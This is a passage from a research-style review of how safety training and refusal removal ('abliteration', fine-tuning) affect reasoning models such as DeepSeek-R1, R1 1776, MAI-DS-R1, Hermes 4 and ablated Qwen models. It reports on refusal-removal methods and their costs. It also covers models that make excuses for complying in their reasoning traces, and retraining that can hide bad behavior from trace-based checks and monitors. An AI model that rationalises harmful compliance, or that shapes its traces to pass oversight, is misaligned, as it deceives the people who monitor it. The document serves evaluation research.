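Because the shift is squared, the penalty applies in both directions and grows quickly with distance. A shift of 2 has four times the penalty of a shift of 1.

| | Harmful responses, 3B | Harmful responses, 7B | GPQA, 3B | GPQA, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 13.3% | 29.7% | 33.3% |
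| Reasoning training | 20.3% | 25.3% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| Reasoning training with the penalty | 10.0% | 11.3% | 25.9% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored safety, but GPQA scores ended below those of the original models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty worked by making long reasoning traces less common, which is a drawback for a method meant to let a model learn to reason.

### How safety training changes the trace

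Safety training can shorten a reasoning trace until it contains almost no reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The original model wrote more than 700 words of reasoning and found one. After fine-tuning on SafeChain, it wrote a shorter trace and wrongly concluded that there was no direct equivalent. After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, its whole trace was a single sentence copied word for word from the training data.

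DirectRefusal's copied trace fully agrees with the refusal that follows it, but it never addresses the particular request, identifies the harm or explains the decision. Short traces are not necessarily bad, since they can still address the request. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter safety traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

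Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain a model is about its next token when it writes words such as "wait" or "alternatively", using entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. On AIME 2024 problems, average entropy fell from 3.12 in the original R1 distillation to 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 and 3.00 after RL. They argue that SFT makes the model explore fewer lines of reasoning and therefore solve fewer problems. But their SFT model's AIME 2024 score rose slightly, from 46.3% to 46.9%, despite its lower entropy.

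Even before safety training, a model's trace and answer often differ in safety. Jiang and colleagues used a classifier to rate traces and answers separately for R1 and its distillations. On StrongREJECT's requests, 22.4% of responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer, so about 35% of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. Only 1.7% of responses had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. This rose to 6.5% on requests disguised to get past refusals, where about 15% of unsafe answers followed a trace that looked safe.

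Safety training doesn't necessarily stop self-jailbreaking. In the model that Yong and Bach retrained with safety examples, about 37% of the safe answers still followed a trace in which the model made an excuse for complying. Yong and Bach found that the model had become less inclined to comply overall, so its refusals no longer depended on a trace free of excuses. A monitor that flagged every trace with an excuse would have raised false alarms on these safe answers.

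### Judging a retrained model by its trace

Training that acts on the trace could hide bad behavior instead of removing it. SafeChain and STAR-1 keep only examples that pass a classifier or judge, and R1's safety reward and the RL used by Jia and colleagues both scored the trace along with the answer. A model can pass these checks by reasoning more safely or by leaving out whatever would fail them, and the resulting traces may look alike.

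How clean or worrying a trace looks after retraining is therefore weak evidence of whether the model has become safer. Evaluators should score the answers first, on harmless as well as harmful requests. To test whether the trace affects the decision to refuse, they can edit it and have the model answer again, much as Yang and colleagues did when they swapped traces. If the model still refuses after they delete every objection from the trace, its refusal didn't depend on those objections.

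## Case reports from released versions of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Qwen models

Researchers made most of the modified models described so far to study them, but companies and hobbyists publish many more for other people to use. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, counts over 6,000 ablated models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, up from about 600 in 2024. Some modified models come with systematic tests. For many others, the only evidence is the maker's description and a few users' complaints or praise.

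Two derivatives are especially relevant because they modify the full DeepSeek-R1, one of the few models in which RL demonstrably helped shape refusals. Both come from companies and target topic censorship.

### R1 1776

The American search company Perplexity released R1 1776 on February 18, 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776* model card, the aim was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability. The stated aim doesn't include removing safety refusals.

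*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes Perplexity's method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a multilingual classifier for those topics, used it to find 40,000 prompts, and discarded those with personal information. It paired the rest with factual answers and with reasoning traces in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* gives the same figures and adds that the company hasn't disclosed where the answers and traces came from. Both articles relay Perplexity's account, so neither independently confirms it.

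Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and judge models rated how often each model evaded the question or gave a sanitized answer.

| Model | Sensitive prompts censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

If R1 1776 still censored its answers to 0.3% of such prompts, there would be no censored answers in a test of 1,000 only about 5% of the time, so this is a strong result for prompts of this kind. But Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test prompts, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the test included topics that the training had left out.

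Reasoning scores barely changed. On AIME 2024, the original and modified versions of the full model differed by 1.2 points, or about a third of one problem. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* model card gives fuller results for a smaller version.

| Test | R1's 70-billion-weight distillation | R1 1776 version |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship of China-related topics | 80.5 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
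| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 65.2 | 65.1 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | 88.4 |

The small losses fit the earlier finding that SFT disturbs reasoning less when the training text resembles what the model would write anyway.

Perplexity taught R1 to answer freely on 300 topics where DeepSeek had taught it different answers, which is a much narrower change than giving it new values. A model that had become more honest in general would presumably also be more candid about other governments or its own mistakes, but Perplexity's test doesn't cover either.

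### How the censorship came back

Rager and colleagues tested the smaller R1 1776 with a program that searches for forbidden topics instead of working through a fixed list. The program prompts a model to name topics it avoids, uses each answer to look for related topics, and then checks separately whether the model declines requests about them. It can therefore find topics that the model's makers never thought to test.

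They ran the program on two copies of the same model, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other compressed to 8 bits, a common way to halve the memory a model needs. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics, including human rights, the Chinese political system, and Taiwan and Hong Kong, while the uncompressed copy refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the compressed copy left its trace empty and declined, the same thought suppression seen in the original distillation, while the uncompressed copy reasoned about the request and described the protests.

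Rager and colleagues didn't trace the cause, but rounding could explain it. Suppose fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01. Both values become 0.50, so compression erases the change. If many of Perplexity's changes were this small, they suppressed the old behavior without removing it from the weights.

The censorship seemed easy to overwrite, since fine-tuning removed it with almost no loss of reasoning ability, but it then returned without any retraining. Researchers measuring durability would have missed how easily the change could be reversed if they had tested only the uncompressed weights for residual refusal.

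The problem also affected customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's paid interface was running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025, seven weeks after the release.

This case provides little evidence about RL, because the distilled model had learned its censorship by imitation. Nobody has reported the same comparison for the full R1.

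### MAI-DS-R1

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a version of R1 fine-tuned on about 350,000 examples about blocked topics and 110,000 examples of safe behavior from a public dataset (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*). The same round of training therefore discouraged topic censorship and encouraged safety refusals. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* model card, R1 wrote the traces and answers for both sets of requests. Hassan and colleagues also mention using internal models for the blocked topics.

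Microsoft tested three versions of R1 on about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages. The original R1 answered about 45% of them, MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%, and R1 1776 answered 99.1%. The difference between the last two is about seven prompts, which could easily be due to chance. Microsoft had no obvious reason to favor Perplexity's model, so this is better evidence for R1 1776 than Perplexity's own test.

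Microsoft's judge model also rated how satisfactory the answers were, and MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1 1776. Hassan and colleagues suggest that R1 1776 gives templated answers that are factual but not always relevant. They may be right, but Microsoft trained MAI-DS-R1 and wrote the judge's guidelines, so the comparison was not independent.

To measure harm, Hassan and colleagues gave the models 320 HarmBench requests and ran a public classifier on the traces and answers separately. In both, MAI-DS-R1 produced less than half as much harmful content as either of the other two models. They also report that the model kept R1's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

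Their published examples suggest a more modest improvement. In one, MAI-DS-R1 declines to print the lyrics of a pop song, while the other two models print them. As in DeepSeek-AI's own HarmBench test, part of the difference probably concerns copyright rather than danger. In another, MAI-DS-R1 first declines to help with car theft, then describes many of the weaknesses that the original R1 described in the same cars. A search for stock refusal phrases would count this response as a refusal.

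Still, the two company projects are good evidence that topic censorship and safety refusals can be changed independently. Someone who wants R1 to discuss Tiananmen Square doesn't have to make it more willing to help with crime. Neither company set out to remove R1's RL-trained safety refusals, so the projects don't show how well those refusals resist removal.

### Hermes 4

Nous Research, an American AI company, used a different method to make models that refuse less. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes three models, with 14, 70 and 405 billion weights, trained only by SFT on about 5 million examples, of which about 3.5 million contain reasoning traces. The team used its RL software to generate and check attempts, but only to select good examples for the models to imitate.

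They measured refusals with their own benchmark of 166 prompts that leading models usually decline, spread across 32 categories. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses. A higher score generally means fewer refusals, but in three categories, including suicide and human trafficking, a refusal earns credit instead.

| Model | Score with a trace | Score without a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | 74.3 | 39.9 |
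| Hermes 4 70B | 59.5 | 49.0 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 34.3 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 16.7 | – |

All seven models that Teknium and colleagues tested in both modes scored higher with a trace. Ri and colleagues saw the same tendency in three of their four models. This is further evidence against the idea that writing a trace protects refusals.

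Hermes 4 is weaker evidence about overwriting because the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have started from the base version of Qwen3, before Alibaba trained it to answer users, so there were few trained refusals to remove. The gap between its score of 55.4% on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-14B's 77.5% also doesn't measure how much removing refusals reduces accuracy, since the two models had entirely different training after the base stage.

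The report gives more detail on traces that don't end. No training example was longer than about 16,000 tokens, yet the 14-billion-weight model often kept reasoning until it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens. Teknium and colleagues fixed this with a second round of SFT on the model's own traces, cut off at 30,000 tokens. They computed the loss only on the tokens that ended the trace or the response, which left the reasoning itself almost unchanged.

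| Test | Unfinished traces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2% → 0.1% | 55.0 → 55.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.9% → 0.1% | 48.7 → 46.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2% → 0.2% | 57.4 → 60.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.0% → 0.1% | 28.6 → 42.5 |

The model gained 13.9 points on LiveCodeBench just by learning to stop. Its original score of 28.6% could make it look worse at programming than it was. If every unfinished attempt counted as wrong, the model had solved about 72% of the problems it finished (28.6 ÷ 40), although those were probably the easier ones.

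Nobody had ablated this model, so endless traces in an ablated derivative don't prove that the ablation caused them. A fair test has to run the original model under the same length limit.

### What makers and users report about ablated versions

The evidence on ablated versions of the R1 distillations, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 is mostly anecdotal. One frequent publisher of such models, huihui-ai, warns in *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-abliterated* that the model may skip its reasoning trace or still refuse, and calls the method "crude". A user, Thynix, reports in *Confused about uncensoring scope* that when asked about the Chinese government's human rights record, the same model left its trace empty and praised the government.

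That is a single exchange, but it is what one would expect from Cyberey and Evans's experiments on thought suppression. It also shows how loosely people use "uncensored", since Thynix expected the edit to remove political censorship, but the method targets safety refusals.

In *bad performance*, another user, gigascake, complained that an ablated R1 distillation gave broken answers, and called an ablated QwQ-32B the best ablated model they had used. huihui-ai's *QwQ-32B-abliterated*, the card for that model, describes the method in the same words as the card for the R1 distillation. One user's report can't establish that QwQ-32B tolerates ablation better, especially since the two edits may have differed in quality. QwQ-32B was itself trained with RL, so a careful test of its ablated version would be valuable.

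Qwen3 seems to have been harder to edit. In *Qwen3 8B abliterated*, mlabonne reports that no single approach worked for every size of Qwen3, and that the model's reasoning mode interfered with removing refusals from its non-reasoning mode. mlabonne calls the published version "fairly experimental" and aimed for it to accept more than 90% of requests while staying coherent. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, huihui-ai warns that the command for switching off reasoning doesn't always work in this larger model. There is no comparison with the original, so it is unclear whether ablation made the command less reliable.

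DuoNeural's *Qwen3-8B Abliterated* (2026) reports that in two of five tests, the model raised safety concerns in its reasoning trace but complied anyway. This resembles the mismatch that Yamaguchi and colleagues found in an ablated Qwen3-8B. But the result is hard to interpret, because the model complied with four of the five requests both before and after the edit, and its output probabilities hardly changed. The edit may have had almost no effect, in which case the original model already had the mismatch.

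Even a more careful maker can leave out the most relevant test, which is whether the model can still reason. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B Uncensored* reproduces the model card for a 2026 derivative. According to the card, the maker counted refusals with reasoning switched off and checked for side effects only in the first token of each response. The maker states that nothing in the card certifies that reasoning survived.

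The one measured rate of endless reasoning is for a Gemma model rather than any of the models discussed here. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 ablated variants, one of which got stuck in a reasoning loop 24% of the time and lost 8.1 points on GPQA. On grade-school mathematics, that variant's main problem was failing to finish, since its accuracy on the problems it did answer fell by only 0.7 points.

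Makers of edited models test their own work and have little reason to publish failures, which distorts the record even if everyone is honest. Suppose an edit actually lowers a test score by 3 points, the measurement has a standard error of 2 points, and makers publish only when they measure a loss below 1 point. They would publish about one in six attempts, and every published model card would understate the damage. Users' complaints tend to overstate it, because people whose model works have less reason to write.

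### Measurements on an ablated Qwen3.5-27B

A LessWrong post, *What does abliteration actually cost*, avoids part of this problem because its author tested a popular model made by someone else. The model is an ablated version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads, and its publisher describes the ablation method as crude.

The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 84.4% to 83.8%. TruthfulQA scores fell more, by 5.75 points on the version with one correct choice per question and by 6.87 points on the version with several.

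The author then predicted that about three quarters of the loss came from the crude method. Arditi and colleagues had chosen their direction by testing many candidates and rejecting those that disturbed harmless answers, and their largest Qwen model had lost only 1.4 points. The author applied the same kind of selection to Qwen3.5-27B and tested all three models together.

| | Original | Popular version | Careful version |
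|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct choice | 40.3% | 34.5% | 35.3% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct choices | 58.4% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| Refused, out of 39 harmful requests | 35 | 7 | 0 |

Careful selection recovered only about 12% of the loss, almost the exact opposite of the prediction. The author concluded that ablation itself caused the other 88%. The version made with careful selection also refused less often than the popular one, so its accuracy gain did not come from leaving refusals in place.

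"Intrinsic" is probably too strong, because the experiment compared only two ways of choosing a direction, both based on differences between averages. Wollschläger and colleagues reduced the TruthfulQA loss in chat models by searching for directions differently, and their method might have helped here too. The refusal counts come from a search for stock phrases, which the author backed up by reading a sample of the careful version's answers.

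Other tests of Qwen3.5 models also found lower scores after ablation. FriendliAI, a hosting company, reports one tester's results for ablated versions of two of the models. Three versions of the 27-billion-weight model lost 3.2, 7.0 and 8.2 points on TruthfulQA. One of them gained 7.7 points in grade-school mathematics, but the scoring rule accepted only answers in a set format, so the gain could come from tidier answers instead of better reasoning. A version of the 9-billion-weight model lost 12.7 points on TruthfulQA and 5.7 in mathematics.

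An apparent sequel on LessWrong, *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you*, tests whether the ablated model has lost knowledge of what is true or has just become more likely to say false things. A probe of the model's internal activity distinguished true statements from false ones almost as well after ablation (86.7%) as before (87.3%). But when the models wrote their own answers to 790 TruthfulQA questions, the share containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6%. For example, the original said the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the ablated version confidently named one.

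The effect varied between models. An ablated Llama model went from 42.2% to 47.7%, while a Gemma model showed no increase. These figures should be treated with caution because the judge models agreed only moderately with human labels and the author ablated each model only once. LessWrong's automated screening also rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by a language model.

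If the result holds, it resembles what happens to refusals in some ablated reasoning models, which can still describe a danger in their traces but no longer act on it. It would also mean that removing refusals can unintentionally weaken honesty, a broader value. The multiple-choice tests can't show whether this reaches the reasoning trace, because they compare the probabilities of ready-made answers and the model writes no trace.

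### Arguments for and against publishing derivatives

The case for derivative models is strongest where the original withholds political information. A user outside China who asks R1 about Tiananmen Square has no reason to accept the Chinese government's limits on the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* argues that open models give their developers soft power because they tend to reflect the developers' values. It welcomes R1 1776 as a way to make a model reflect its users' values instead.

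Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular ablation tool, extends this argument to safety refusals. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. On this view, a model is an information tool like a search engine, and criminals' use of it is no stronger an objection than their use of search engines.

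Unrestricted models also have practical uses. Michigan Public quotes a security executive who thinks they could help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher who suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, one company sells access to modified open models so that security teams can reproduce attacks that standard models refuse to help with.

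The same features help people with worse aims. NPR's examples include a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and someone on a crime forum who wanted help with scam calls. These are anecdotes too, and they don't show how much the models added to what the users could already find. Better evidence is hard to collect because the models run on private computers, where their developers can't see what people ask.

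The terrorism researcher Samuel Hunter worries less about the information ablated models provide than about the encouragement they give. Some respond enthusiastically to a plan for violence, which could push an isolated person closer to acting on it. Measuring residual refusal doesn't capture this risk, because a model that complies reluctantly and one that praises the plan would both count as having stopped refusing.

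MAI-DS-R1 restored answers on censored topics while adding safety training, so opposition to political censorship alone doesn't justify removing safety refusals. Removing them requires a separate reason, such as security research or distrust of the companies that set the limits.

Hosting sites could restrict models that people have modified for harmful purposes, but this would also hinder legitimate researchers, and Weidmann is already working to keep the ablation tool available if the sites take such models down. Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-OSS, but filtering can also remove material that doctors and scientists need.
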